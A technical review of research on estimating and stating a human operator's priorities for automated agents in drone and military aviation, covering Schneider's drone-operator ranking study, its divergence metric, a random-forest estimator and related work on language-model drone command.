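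Schneider has several objections to associate systems. Their designers assume that operators want to reach their goals by the methods built into the graph. When equipment or tactics change, engineers have to revise and retest the graph. Other agents can receive the associate's recommended actions but not the reasoning behind them. Operators also have trouble correcting an estimate they cannot see. The four buttons in the helicopter addressed this last problem for the crew, but not for other agents.

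*Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) presents an early concept for recognising what a pilot is trying to do without relying on ready-made plans, which can become useless when the situation changes. The software would work out how the pilot might pursue each possible goal from the current situation, then compare these plans with what the pilot is doing. This could recognise a plan that nobody wrote down in advance, although designers would still have to specify the possible goals and what each action does.

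### Miller's objection and the use of plays

Christopher Miller, who had worked on the helicopter associate, argued in 2017 against relying on inference. According to Schneider's summary, he said that recognising intent and acting on it automatically is prone to error and leads to miscommunication between people and agents. Pilots who have given an instruction at least know what the agent should be doing, but otherwise they may not realise that it has inferred a new intention until the aircraft does something unexpected.

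Miller proposed that operators use plays, short names for plans that the operator and agents both know, as in team sports. For example, a drone pilot might call "overwatch" and select a compound. The route planner would set up an orbit, the sensor tracker would point the camera at the compound, and the health monitor would check that enough fuel remained to get home. The pilot wouldn't have to instruct the three agents separately and would know which plan they were following.

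However, designers have to prepare plays in advance, and a play leaves many details open. Schneider points out that an order at one level implies behaviour at lower levels, so an agent may still need to know the situation and the operator's intent to carry out a play correctly. "Overwatch", for example, does not specify whether to fly high to avoid notice or low to get a better picture. Designers could create a separate play for each version, but five such choices with two options each would turn one play into 32.

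### Schneider's division

Schneider combines the two approaches. The operator states *what* to do, with a play or an ordinary command. The intent agent estimates *how* the operator wants it done, from the situation and the operator's actions, and publishes its estimate as a ranked list of priorities. The operator can see this list, change the rank of any priority, and suspend some limits on the agents, such as a minimum safe altitude when the aircraft has to land. Schneider mostly leaves out *why* intent, because he thinks current agents have little use for it.

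Stating the tasks adds little work for the operator, even though tasks change faster than priorities. A pilot who wants the camera to follow a different car has to select that car anyway, whereas ranking priorities would be an extra job. Schneider also doubts that current agents can model the team's work well enough to infer its tasks reliably.

This division suits an agent that has more data than the operator, because priorities often depend on things that sensors measure, such as fuel and distance from known threats. If trained crews usually start saving fuel under a particular combination of these conditions, the agent can recognise that combination without the pilot describing it. But the task often comes from an order or a telephone call that only the pilot has heard.

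The division works less well when the reason for a priority is also missing from the data, as with the ground commander's radio request to keep the back gate in view. The pilot then has to state the priority, or correct the estimate after noticing the mistake.

Experienced people may also want different things in the same situation. In *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2026), Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues asked two Finnish air force commanders to give their intent for two simulated air defence operations. Each commander weighted three criteria: keeping their own aircraft safe, destroying enemy aircraft and saving missiles. Both put the safety of their own aircraft first, but in the first operation one ranked destroying enemy aircraft above saving missiles and the other did the reverse. Each kept the same order with all five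 weighting methods.

Software that estimated priorities only from the starting situation would have assigned the same ranking to both commanders and been wrong about one of them. The commanders agreed in the second operation. Two people are too few to show how common such differences are, but an estimator needs to allow for them.

The experiment also tested whether commanders can usefully state their priorities. One group of staff officers planned from the written intent alone. A second group also had the commander's weights and a model that scored 2,041 possible plans against the three criteria. The commanders, who had helped to develop the model, judged that the second group's plans matched their intent better in simulation. They found a ranking easiest to give, but preferred methods that let them express how much more one criterion mattered than another.

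Commanders planning an operation have more time to rank their priorities than a pilot in flight. But a pilot could give a general ranking before take-off, and the agent could start from that and estimate only how the priorities change during the mission.

Letting the operator correct the estimate helps only if the operator checks it. Wood and colleagues warn that people become complacent when their only job is to monitor, and then make more errors. If the estimate is usually right, a busy pilot may stop looking at it and miss an error.

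### Commanding several drones with one sentence

Language models have made it easier to state a task. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an operator speaks to the system or marks an image, and a language model turns this into a structured description with fields for the task, target, priority, constraints and area. The model then divides the work among several drones and writes the code to control them. The operator sees a summary of the plan, can view the reasoning and code, and can ask for changes before approving it.

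Ten operators with varying experience tested the system with three simulated drones. One drone mapped a disaster area, another searched for survivors and the third relayed communications. Each operator attempted ten scenarios with each of four methods, for 400 trials in total.

| Method | Successful missions | Average mission time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators write the code themselves | 87% | 1,295 seconds | 71.2 |
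| Language model without specialist knowledge or worked examples | 11% | 393 seconds | 68.5 |
| Full system without operator review | 62% | 387 seconds | 42.8 |
| Full system with operator review | 94% | 463 seconds | 28.3 |

Operator review added 76 seconds to the average mission and raised the success rate by 32 percentage points. It caught misunderstandings and also let operators give the system new information about the environment. Half of the failures without review happened when a drone flew into a wind zone that had appeared after the mission began. With review, an operator who received a weather alert could tell the system to avoid that area. The agent could not have learned about the wind zone by understanding the original request better.

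The comparison with manual control overstates the advantage of the new system, because the manual operators had to write and debug Python code. A normal drone control station would be a stronger baseline. Workload fell by 42.9 points, or about 60 per cent, between the two conditions, although the paper gives the fall as 42.9 per cent.

A spoken command can also go wrong before any planning starts. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) tested software that converts speech into one of 13 actions, a drone or team, details such as a location, and a confidence score. Using synthetic speech in 11 accents, they found that the software identified both the action and the drone or team correctly for 70.5 per cent of clean recordings and 62.9 per cent of noisy ones. They had deliberately left the drone's name out of some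 commands and used a small model that can run locally, so a larger model with complete commands might do better.

Some of the errors involved meaning as well as sound. The software had trouble distinguishing "suspend", which makes a drone hover, from "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land. An operator who says "stop what you are doing" could mean either. The design therefore requires confirmation of critical commands, even when the software's confidence is high. Designers still have to allow for misinterpretation when they ask operators to state their intent.

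These short commands also leave out most of the operator's priorities. The format that Ameri and colleagues use has no field for saving battery power or avoiding notice. Sautenkov and colleagues built a system that sends up to five drones in response to requests such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". This request does not specify whether the operator wants a quick answer or a complete search, which houses matter most, or how many false alarms are acceptable.

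The designers made some of these choices in advance. Their software selects no more than 15 points to inspect and divides them among the drones so that the last one returns as early as possible. It reports an image when the score for a possible incident passes a fixed threshold. In the house-fire tests, five drones took an average of 363 seconds, whereas they would need about 719 seconds to photograph the whole map. Photographing the whole map would not depend on the software choosing the right places to look. In five of the 11 failed missions, the software had placed no inspection point near the incident.

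An operator who valued completeness over speed might have preferred the slower search. Adding "be thorough, even if it takes longer" to the request would take only a few seconds, but the operator would have to realise that the software makes this trade-off, and the software would need a way to act on the instruction. Otherwise the designers' choice applies, though the operator may never have considered it.

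### How to choose

A rough calculation can help a designer decide. Let *s* be the time it takes to state an item of intent, and *L* the time lost if the agent acts on a wrong version of it. Let *p* be the chance that the agent infers the item wrongly and nobody corrects it in time, and *q* the chance that it misinterprets a statement and nobody corrects that in time. Inference saves time on average if

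(*p* − *q*) × *L* < *s*.

Suppose stating a priority takes 8 seconds, *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is 2 per cent. If a mistake wastes 60 seconds, the expected extra loss from inference is 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 seconds, so inference is better. If the mistake makes the crew lose a target for ten minutes, the expected extra loss is 48 seconds, so the operator should state the priority. The formula is unsuitable for decisions such as firing a weapon, where a mistake can kill people and nobody can undo it.

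For a drone crew watching a compound, the choices might look like this:

| What the agent needs to know | Main source of evidence | Result of a mistake | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which car to follow | Orders and the pilot's judgement | The crew loses the target | The pilot selects the car |
| Whether saving fuel matters more than speed | Fuel, distance and threat data | The aircraft wastes some fuel or time | The agent estimates, and the pilot can correct it |
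| How much risk to the aircraft is acceptable | The commander's judgement | The agents use the wrong priorities all mission | The crew states it before take-off |
| Whether to keep the back gate in view | A radio request | The camera misses someone leaving | The pilot states it |
| Whether to fire | Orders, rules and human judgement | People may die | The crew gives an explicit command and confirms it |

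Whether the agent should infer a priority or the operator should state it depends most on the source of evidence. If the reason for a priority is not in the agent's data and has little effect on the operator's visible actions, a better algorithm will not recover it. Designers should also check whether experienced operators agree when they face the same situation. The agent can learn a common pattern if they agree, but otherwise it needs a statement from each operator or a record of that person's earlier choices.

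Some priorities are hard to put into words. The security analysts in Moosmann's experiment usually judged alarms correctly but could seldom justify their answers, and operators like these may describe what they want poorly. An agent may learn more from their past decisions, as long as its data include the conditions that led to those decisions.

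## Defining the operator's priorities and collecting data on them

Before an agent can estimate a pilot's priorities, its designers need a list of priorities that both the pilot and the software can use. They also need examples of how experienced operators rank those priorities in known situations, because the estimator is trained to reproduce those rankings.

### From a mission to a list of priorities

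Schneider used goal-directed task analysis both to build his list and to trace each decision to the information behind it. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes a step-by-step guide by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley, who developed the method. The analyst starts with the overall goal of a job, such as "plan and execute the mission" for an army operations officer, and divides it into main goals, usually three to six, and then into subgoals. The analyst writes the decisions under each subgoal as questions.

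A goal here is something the person is trying to achieve. Filling in a report is a task, not a goal, and tasks change whenever the equipment does. Jones and Endsley also advise against yes-or-no questions, though one of their examples, for an army intelligence officer, is "Can I safely deploy my assets?" To answer it, the officer needs to know about the terrain, the weather, the enemy's likely movements and how long the assets will take to collect information.

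Most data on the operator's priorities comes from interviews. Jones and Endsley recommend interviewing experts one at a time, for no more than two hours, and asking why they want each piece of data. A pilot who asks for the altitude may want to know how far the aircraft has strayed from its assigned height, or how close it is to the ground. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, an online discussion among practitioners, Dulude (2024) asked how to turn interviews into a tree of goals. Endsley replied that she usually drafts one after the first interview and revises it after each later one. Different experts concentrate on different goals, so the interviewer can also use the draft to find gaps.

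Researchers still use the method for new systems. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, applied it to a person guiding 20 simulated robots towards a target while hazards appeared around them. They sorted the resulting information into six groups, including the robots' positions, the hazards and the robots already lost. They used these groups to design the operator's display and used the underlying information to write questions to ask during pauses in the task.

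Jones and Endsley deliberately leave priorities out of the analysis, because priorities change with the situation. Schneider therefore added two things. He attached these priorities, or quality goals, to the mission goals they affect, and he attached data elements, meaning specific readings available in the system, to the information behind each decision. For the crew watching a compound when a new airspace restriction cuts across its path, one branch might look like this:

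- **Goal:** keep the compound under observation.
- **Decision:** which detour gives the best view for the fuel it uses?
- **Information needed:** fuel remaining, the boundary of the restriction, the view from each route, and which part of the compound matters most.
- **Data elements:** the fuel reading, the boundary coordinates, and the aircraft's and camera's positions.
- **Quality goals:** keep the target in view, and stay in the area as long as possible.

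The data elements don't include which part of the compound matters most, because that information came over the radio. Jones and Endsley advise analysts to record what people would ideally know, whether or not current technology can supply it. If analysts do this, any information without a matching data element shows where an estimator will be missing the reason for a priority.

### Six tests for a quality goal

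Experts can name far more priorities than an agent can use, so Schneider gives six tests for a useful quality goal. The table applies them to "maximise time on station" (staying in the area as long as possible) and "operate safely". Its examples are illustrative.

| Test | "Maximise time on station" | "Operate safely" |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent serve it by changing what it does? | Yes, the autopilot can fly at a more economical speed | Yes |
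| Does it make sense to operators? | Yes | Yes |
| Can software interpret it? | Yes, from fuel and fuel burn | Not without a more exact definition |
| Can an agent pursue it to a greater or lesser degree? | Yes | Only once someone has defined it |
| Can an agent sacrifice it for something else? | Yes, to reach a target quickly | No |
| Can operators distinguish it from the other goals? | Yes | Not easily, since manoeuvrability also affects safety |

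Schneider rejects "operate safely" as a priority because it would be hard for software to interpret and for operators to separate from other goals, and because nobody would expect an agent to violate it. A priority that every operator always puts first would also give the agents no guidance on when to behave differently.

He splits it into an execution constraint, "Do not operate above critical thresholds", which limits what the agents may do, and a quality goal, "Avoid operation outside normal range", which they can trade against other quality goals. Suppose an engine normally runs below 600°C and suffers damage above 700°C. The constraint makes the autopilot keep the engine below 700°C at all times. Whether it lets the engine run between 600°C and 700°C depends on how the pilot ranks the goals. It would stay out of that range on a quiet surveillance flight, but might enter it if the pilot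 cared more about escaping a missile.

Unlike quality goals, execution constraints have no rank. Each is in one of three states: *normal*, *enforced* or *overridden*. A minimum safe altitude of 5,000 feet is normal while the aircraft cruises at 12,000 feet, because it is not affecting anything. If the autopilot descends to give the camera a better view and has to stop at 5,000 feet, the constraint is enforced. To land, the pilot has to set it to overridden so that every agent ignores it.

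One designated agent reports whether a constraint is normal or enforced. Only the operator can override a constraint, and only if it is soft, such as the minimum altitude. Displaying the state lets the pilot see that the autopilot stopped descending because of a limit, not because it misjudged what the pilot wanted. Schneider's experiment covered only the quality goals and did not test this part of the design.

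### The drone study

The operators were seven men from a working drone squadron, four pilots and three sensor operators, who averaged 1,489 flight hours on drones. All regularly flew surveillance missions. The pilots also regularly flew close air support, in which the crew attacks targets near friendly troops, but the sensor operators did so infrequently.

Schneider ran the study in the squadron's relaxation room at an Air National Guard base in Battle Creek, Michigan. Each operator controlled a simulated drone alone, from a station that combined jobs the crew would normally share. An experimenter helped with intelligence and communications, and played the other people in the mission from a second desk. Because the station was unfamiliar, each operator had about an hour of training first.

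Interviews with drone pilots and a review of documents had produced nine quality goals. They included keeping custody of a target (not losing track of it), staying manoeuvrable, searching effectively, reaching a target on time and keeping the option of a second attack. The simulator had only two agents, an autopilot and a warning system, so Schneider wrote the goals for a future aircraft with several more, including a route planner. The operators therefore ranked priorities partly for agents that did not yet exist.

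Each operator flew three missions, none longer than 40 minutes of simulated time:

1. The crew watches a compound until an airspace restriction threatens its route. An important suspect then leaves by car and makes several stops. At the last one, his group turns hostile and the operator receives an order to strike.
2. A search for targets stops when the aircraft's generator fails. After resetting it, the operator finds the targets, strikes one and supports a crewed aircraft's attack on another. The crewed aircraft goes down, and the operator searches for its pilot.
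3. The drone has to pass a thunderstorm to meet a convoy on time. It later loses its control link for a short period, then follows the convoy into a firefight, strikes an enemy vehicle and tracks two others.

Each mission alternated stable periods with disturbances designed to change the operator's priorities. At five to seven preset points, the experimenter paused the simulation and the operator dragged the nine goals into order of priority. Schneider borrowed the pause from freeze-and-ask tests of situation awareness, but left the displays on because they showed nothing about the operator's priorities. The simulator contains no correct answer about priorities, so the operator's ranking has to serve as the ground truth.

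The pauses came at set events in the mission rather than at set times. In the first mission, for example, one came after the order to strike but before the strike. This made the rankings comparable even though some operators reached that point much sooner than others. The situations were similar but not identical, because each operator had flown his own route.

### Measuring the distance between two rankings

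To compare rankings, Schneider used a measure he calls divergence:

divergence = 2 × Σ|*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>| / (*n*² − (*n* mod 2))

Here *n* is the number of goals, *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are a goal's ranks in the two lists, and Σ adds up the differences across all the goals. *n* mod 2 is 1 if *n* is odd and 0 if it is even. The formula divides the total difference by the largest possible total, so the result runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that differ as much as possible.

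With nine goals, the denominator is 81 − 1 = 80. If two operators rank the goals identically except for swapping the top two, the rank of each of those two goals differs by one place, so the total difference is 2 and the divergence is 2 × 2 / 80 = 0.05.

| Difference between two rankings of nine goals | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring goals swap places | 0.05 |
| Two separate pairs of neighbours swap places | 0.10 |
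| The first and fifth goals swap places | 0.20 |
| The first and last goals swap places | 0.40 |
| Average for two random rankings | 0.67 |
| One ranking is the reverse of the other | 1.00 |

Schneider used divergence thresholds of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, which are rules of thumb. A divergence of 0.40 is equivalent to one operator's top priority being another's lowest, with everything else the same. Only about 6 per cent of random pairs would diverge by that much or less.

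The measure gives every position in the ranking equal weight. Swapping the first two goals produces a difference of 0.05, and so does swapping the last two, although an autopilot would probably change its behaviour only after the first swap. Two rankings can also differ by more than 0.40 and still have the same top goal.

### Priorities changed during the missions

Operators changed their rankings during missions, and none gave exactly the same ranking twice in a mission. Schneider compared all the rankings each operator gave within a mission, which covered 21 combinations of operator and mission. The typical divergence was significantly above 0.40 in 12 of them, significantly below in one, and not significantly different from 0.40 in the other eight.

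Operators' priorities changed less regularly from one pause to the next. Each operator's changes were sometimes very small and sometimes large, with no consistent pattern across operators. Schneider concludes that priorities shift over several events without necessarily jumping at each one.

Some of the change may be noise, because Schneider told operators to put currently irrelevant goals at the bottom of the list in any order. If an operator orders four irrelevant goals randomly each time, the average divergence is 0.125 even if the top five never move. With five irrelevant goals, the average is 0.20 and the maximum is 0.30. Random ordering of the same few goals is therefore unlikely to explain the largest changes, but it could explain many small ones. Asking operators to rank the goals twice in an unchanged situation would have measured this noise directly, but Schneider reports no such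 test.

The rankings also showed weaknesses in the list. "Maximise mission effects" stayed near the top throughout, so it hardly distinguished one situation from another, and Schneider suggests narrowing it to weapon effects. Staying in the area as long as possible ranked first only once, but this may not reflect priorities in real flights, because these missions were short and began with full tanks.

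### Operators often disagreed

Schneider also checked whether the operators agreed by comparing every pair of operators' rankings at each of 19 pauses. Divergence was significantly above 0.40 at 12 pauses, not significantly different from 0.40 at five, and significantly below 0.40 at two.

The operators' rankings were still more alike than chance would produce at 17 of the 19 pauses, and the other two had data from only four operators. But people with the same training would be expected to agree more than chance. Two operators in the same situation often differed about as much as one operator did between different points in a mission, so, as with the two Finnish air force commanders, knowing the situation would not be enough to predict an operator's ranking.

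The exact counts warrant some caution because the 21 pairs come from only seven operators. Each operator appears in six pairs, so one unusual ranking affects six comparisons. Tests that treat the pairs as independent observations can make the results look more certain than they are.

Schneider then removed the operator who contributed most to the disagreement in each mission. He also left out one operator's second mission, because the simulator had failed and the pauses no longer matched everyone else's. With these exclusions, the number of pauses where divergence was significantly above 0.40 fell from 12 to four. Divergence was significantly below 0.40 at three pauses and not significantly different from it at the other 12. He describes the remaining operators' intent as cohesive.

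Leaving out the failed simulation is justified because that operator faced a different situation from the others. The other removals are harder to defend, because removing the person who differs most from the group always lowers the average divergence, even if everyone ranks the goals at random. Removing people also leaves fewer pairs, which makes a significant result less likely. A divergence that is "not significantly above 0.40" might still be 0.40, which is a large disagreement.

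Evidence that an operator misunderstood a goal or had rarely flown that type of mission could justify excluding him. The sensor operators had limited experience of close air support, but the analysis of agreement identifies operators only by number, so readers cannot tell whether the outliers were sensor operators. There is also no evidence that the outliers had worse priorities. Schneider did not measure mission performance, and every operator completed every mission apart from the simulator failure.

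The reduced data show that most operators shared a rough pattern. They do not show how well a common estimator would serve a squadron, because a squadron would still include the people removed from the data, whom the estimator would serve worst. Schneider suggests that more training with the goals could bring operators closer together, and that the outliers are a reason to tailor estimates to individuals.

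### What a forced ranking misses

A ranking shows which priority matters more but not by how much. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) uses weights instead. The operator tells a ground robot how to travel by mixing three colours, which stand for "quickly", "stealthily" and "efficiently". The proportions of the colours become the weights, which add up to one.

The weights can matter even when the order is the same. Suppose a planner has found two routes and scored each for time, exposure to the enemy and fuel, where lower is better:

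| | Time | Exposure | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Covered route | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

One operator gives speed, stealth and fuel weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The direct route then scores (0.50 × 0.2) + (0.30 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.5) = 0.47 and the covered route scores 0.41, so the planner chooses the covered route, which has the lower score. A second operator uses weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The direct route then scores 0.32 and the covered route about 0.46, so the planner chooses the direct route. Both operators ranked the criteria in the same order, so an agent that had only their rankings could not tell that they wanted different routes.

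Weights take more effort to give than rankings, and their meaning depends on how the software scales each score. People also like rankings. Hamm (1992), in *Evaluation of Relative Importance Judgment Methods in the Context of Causal Prediction*, asked 153 US Army officers to judge how important eight factors were to the success of two planned missions. Each officer tried two of five methods. Officers preferred ranking in 42 of its 61 comparisons with other methods, more than any alternative.

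The officers' rankings did not agree much. The average correlation between two officers' rankings was 0.26 for an attack across a river and 0.07 for a search for a crashed helicopter, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was somewhat higher, at 0.32 and 0.21, when officers estimated how the chance of success would change if a specific fact were different. These figures do not transfer directly to drone crews, because the officers answered brief problems in a postal questionnaire and judged causes of success rather than their own priorities.

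In one of Hamm's examples, a helicopter had crashed in a foggy valley. When asked what would happen if the fog lifted, 16 officers thought the mission would be more likely to succeed, 33 thought it would be less likely, and nine thought it would make no difference. Officers who agreed that the fog was important could still have disagreed about whether they wanted it to lift, and a single label can hide that disagreement.

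Hamm also points out that "important" has several meanings. If a commander calls one flank more important than another, the staff may need to check it more often, but if the commander calls information about the enemy important, the staff may need to get it first. A drone pilot who ranks "keep custody" first may mean that losing the target would ruin the mission, or that keeping it in view is currently the hardest job. The autopilot might need to respond differently to each meaning.

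A forced ranking also prevents operators from giving two goals equal priority or marking a goal as irrelevant, which is why the order at the bottom of Schneider's lists was arbitrary. A "not relevant now" button would remove much of that noise. A simple ranking cannot express conditions either, such as "ignore fuel until we have just enough to get home, then put it first".

Designers could check an operator's ranking of priorities by also asking the operator to choose between courses of action. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had people rank possible courses of action and used the agreement between their rankings to measure how similarly they interpreted a commander's intent. In a drone study, the experimenter could show each operator three detours and ask which was best. If operators with different priorities chose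 the same detour, their disagreement would make little difference to route planning.

### Interviews and activity logs

A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it, which interviews can uncover. In one study, seven Swedish specialists talked through a reconnaissance mission set around 2040, in which a fighter pilot works with an uncrewed aircraft. Four were experienced fighter pilots, one operated drones from the ground and two were experts on uncrewed aircraft. Each played the fighter pilot for an hour while the interviewer introduced new events.

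The researchers sorted the answers into six levels. From top to bottom, these were (1) the pilot's understanding of the situation, (2) goals, (3) values and trade-offs, (4) plans and procedures, (5) control activities, and (6) physical equipment and surroundings. *Modelling situated intent for human-autonomy teaming* (2024) uses the same six levels and defines intent as a commitment to choices, shaped by the situation's constraints.

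The specialists largely agreed on how to take over control of the uncrewed aircraft from a ground station, a task for which they expected to follow a standard procedure. They disagreed about what to do if the aircraft lost its data link. Four, including three of the fighter pilots, would continue the mission as long as the aircraft kept to its search plan. The two drone experts saw a danger to people on the ground and would abort the mission and bring the aircraft down at a designated site. The fourth fighter pilot was most worried about the information on board and was prepared to destroy the aircraft.

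These specialists had different views of what the problem was, and their priorities followed from those views. Schneider's third mission also included a lost link, so his operators may have differed in similar ways that the rankings could not explain. But seven interviews are too few to show how common each view is, and people may not do in flight what they say they would do. The interviews also produced no numerical measure that an estimator could learn to predict.

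The search-and-rescue platform of Prem Maben and colleagues at Lund University uses the same six levels but records behaviour as it happens. Its log separates what the operator looks at, decides and does. In the sample mission, the operator marks a survivor's location and speeds up along a clear path, then backs the ground robot away from debris and decides to save time by working without the drone.

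This kind of log could show changes that happen between Schneider's pauses, and it does not interrupt the operator. However, an action can have several explanations. The log can record that the operator did not call the drone, but that the operator was trying to save time has to be inferred. Prem Maben and colleagues have demonstrated the platform on one example mission and have not yet produced an estimator, so nobody knows how often such inferences would be right.

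The three kinds of data could support one another. Interviews before the study would show which goals operators understand differently, and the log would show when their behaviour changed. Pausing a few times for operators to rank their goals would then provide training data for the estimator. If an operator's behaviour changed sharply between two pauses but the ranking stayed the same, the researchers could replay that moment and ask the operator why.

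## Building the estimator and scoring it

An estimator has to predict the rankings the drone operators gave at each pause, using only the simulator's log. Schneider had 131 of these rankings from 21 missions. He turned the log into a regular series of descriptions of each flight, trained an algorithm to match descriptions with rankings, and tested it on missions he had kept out of the training data.

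### From the simulator's log to a description

Each event notice in the log has a time, a type, the system it concerns, up to six values and up to two positions. For example, a notice that the aircraft has moved gives its speed, altitude, heading, navigation mode, attitude, bank angle and coordinates. The simulator logged some notices every two seconds and others only when something happened, such as a new airspace restriction.

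Because the algorithm needs the same set of features every time, the software cut each mission into four-second windows and used the latest notice of each type to update a list of 113 features. These cover the operator's use of the displays, the aircraft, the camera, navigation, the weather and important locations. It also replaced names with roles, such as "customer" for a call sign in a chat room, so that a pattern from one mission could apply to another with different names.

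The number of other aircraft, vehicles and airspace restrictions kept changing, so the software could not give each one its own feature. Instead, it divided the area around the aircraft into four zones, and did the same around the point that the camera was watching. For each zone, it scored each type of object by how many there were and how close they were. Three types, four zones and two centres make 24 features. The scores can show that several vehicles are near the target, but not which one the crew cares about.

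Training also required a ranking for each description. The log produced fewer than 7,000 descriptions, but there were only 131 rankings, so Schneider applied each ranking to the whole situation it best matched. For example, a ranking given while the crew was watching the compound also covered the period after they had dealt with the airspace restriction and gone back to watching. This assumes that an operator's priorities stay the same throughout a situation.

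### Label ranking with a random forest

Label ranking puts all the labels in order for each example, whereas ordinary classification picks just one, such as the operator's top goal. Nine goals have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, too many for an algorithm to learn each as a separate class from 131 examples. Schneider adapted a method from *Random Forest for Label Ranking* (Zhou and Qiu, 2016) that builds new rankings by averaging old ones.

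A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. A tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether the nearest airspace restriction is within five miles. The results lead to a leaf, which holds training examples that had the same results.

To choose its questions, a tree considers only the top goal in each ranking. It looks for the question that best separates examples with different top goals, which it measures with entropy:

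*E* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of examples with a given top goal. Suppose a tree has eight examples, four with "keep custody" first and four with "stay manoeuvrable" first, so the entropy is 1. If a question splits them into two groups of four, each with three of one kind and one of the other, the entropy falls to 0.81. A question that separates the two kinds completely reduces it to 0, so the tree would split on that question.

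The leaf then combines the rankings of its examples with a Borda count, which averages each goal's rank and sorts the goals by the result. Suppose a leaf holds two rankings of three goals:

| Goal | Rank in the first example | Rank in the second example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep custody | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Stay manoeuvrable | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Stay in the area | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |

The leaf's ranking is custody, staying in the area, then manoeuvrability, an order that neither example contained. The forest applies the same count to the rankings from all its trees. If two more trees give "custody, manoeuvrability, area" and "manoeuvrability, custody, area", the average ranks are 1.33 for custody, 2 for manoeuvrability and 2.67 for staying in the area, which is the final order.

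Averaging lets the forest predict rankings that are missing from its training data, but it can also produce a compromise that suits nobody. If half the operators in a leaf put speed first and stealth last, and the other half do the opposite, the average ranks both goals in the middle.

Zhou and Qiu compared their method with six others, counting different settings of the same algorithm separately, on 16 standard data sets from a public repository. Their method had the best average rank but was significantly better than only one of the others. The rankings in the data sets derive from ordinary classification and regression data, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method predicts people's priorities.

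### Five models and five test missions

Schneider trained five versions of the forest, which he called models. All five used the ordinary flight data but differed in whether they also had the fuel figures, the operator's top goal and the operator's identity. The fuel figures were the fuel level and the time left until it fell to a set minimum.

| Model | Fuel figures | Operator's top goal | Operator's identity | Overall score (lower is better) |
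|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 0.574 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 0.530 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.526 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.418 |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | 0.552 |

He used 16 missions for training and five for testing. He drew the five at random, on the condition that they include each of the three scripted missions and at least three operators.

Keeping whole missions together was important because two descriptions taken four seconds apart are nearly identical, and a forest trained on one can easily match the other. When Schneider first tuned the forest, he instead divided the individual descriptions at random, and the scores were unrealistically good.

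### Results

The static test used the two descriptions closest to each pause, 56 in all. The median divergence, the distance between the estimated ranking and the operator's own, was between 0.40 and 0.45 for the five models, with no significant difference between them. Random rankings average 0.67, so the forest did better than chance, but its typical error was still at least as large as swapping the operator's first and last goals. Some of that error was unavoidable because the operators had put irrelevant goals in an arbitrary order.

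The dynamic test used all 2,353 descriptions from the five missions. The median divergence was 0.50, or 0.40 without the worst mission. The two missions with the largest errors in the static test came from operators who had disagreed most with their colleagues.

Schneider then compared these errors with the disagreement between operators. For each situation, he calculated the divergence between every pair of operators and took the middle half of the results as a band. If the forest's estimates were as close to an operator's ranking as another operator's ranking usually is, about a quarter of its errors would fall below the band, half within it and a quarter above.

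| Distance from the operator's ranking | Expected | Best model (model 4) | Range for all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the band (closer) | 25% | 40.8% | 28.9–40.8% |
| Within the band | 50% | 42.8% | 42.4–54.8% |
| Above the band (further away) | 25% | 16.4% | 16.4–21.9% |

The overall scores in the earlier table combine these results, so a model scores better when fewer of its estimates are above the band and more are below it. Schneider concluded from these scores that the forest was more accurate than the band, which he called the "situation baseline". *Estimating Operationalized Intent using Random Forests* (Schneider, Engle and Miller, 2022) repeated this conclusion.

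The forest was also stable, with more than 80 per cent of its estimates unchanged from the previous one. An operator would find it hard to work with a list that kept changing, but stability is not evidence of accuracy, because a list that never changed would score 100 per cent on this measure.

### What the best model had to work with

The best model's data included the operator's top goal, which came from the same ranking it had to predict, so the model had part of the answer. An estimator that puts the right goal first and orders the other eight at random has an average divergence of 0.525, compared with 0.67 for a completely random ranking.

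The top goal was among the five features that the best model's trees split on most often. Yet adding it improved the overall score only from 0.574 to 0.552, or from 0.530 to 0.526 when the model already had the fuel figures, possibly because Schneider did not force the forest to put the stated goal first. A better design would do so and score only the eight goals the software had to estimate.

The operator's identity improved the score most, from 0.526 to 0.418. It can help only if the training data include the same person. Each operator flew three missions, and the five test missions came from at least three people, so at most one test operator could have been missing from the training data. The result is relevant to a squadron that keeps records on each pilot, but it does not show how well the forest would work for a new pilot.

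The fuel figures may have acted as a clock. Every mission started with full tanks and the aircraft burned fuel at an almost constant rate, so the fuel level showed how long the mission had been running. Elapsed time is a good clue to what is happening in a scripted mission, but it would be a much weaker one on real flights, where events do not follow a script. Schneider acknowledges that the fuel figures gave the forest information about sequence, and the three best models all had them. But they cannot explain all of the forest's accuracy, because model 1 did about as well in the static test without them.

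Other features could also have identified the script. Each of the three missions had seven flights, and at most three of them could have been in the test set, so the forest had been trained on at least four flights of every mission it was tested on.

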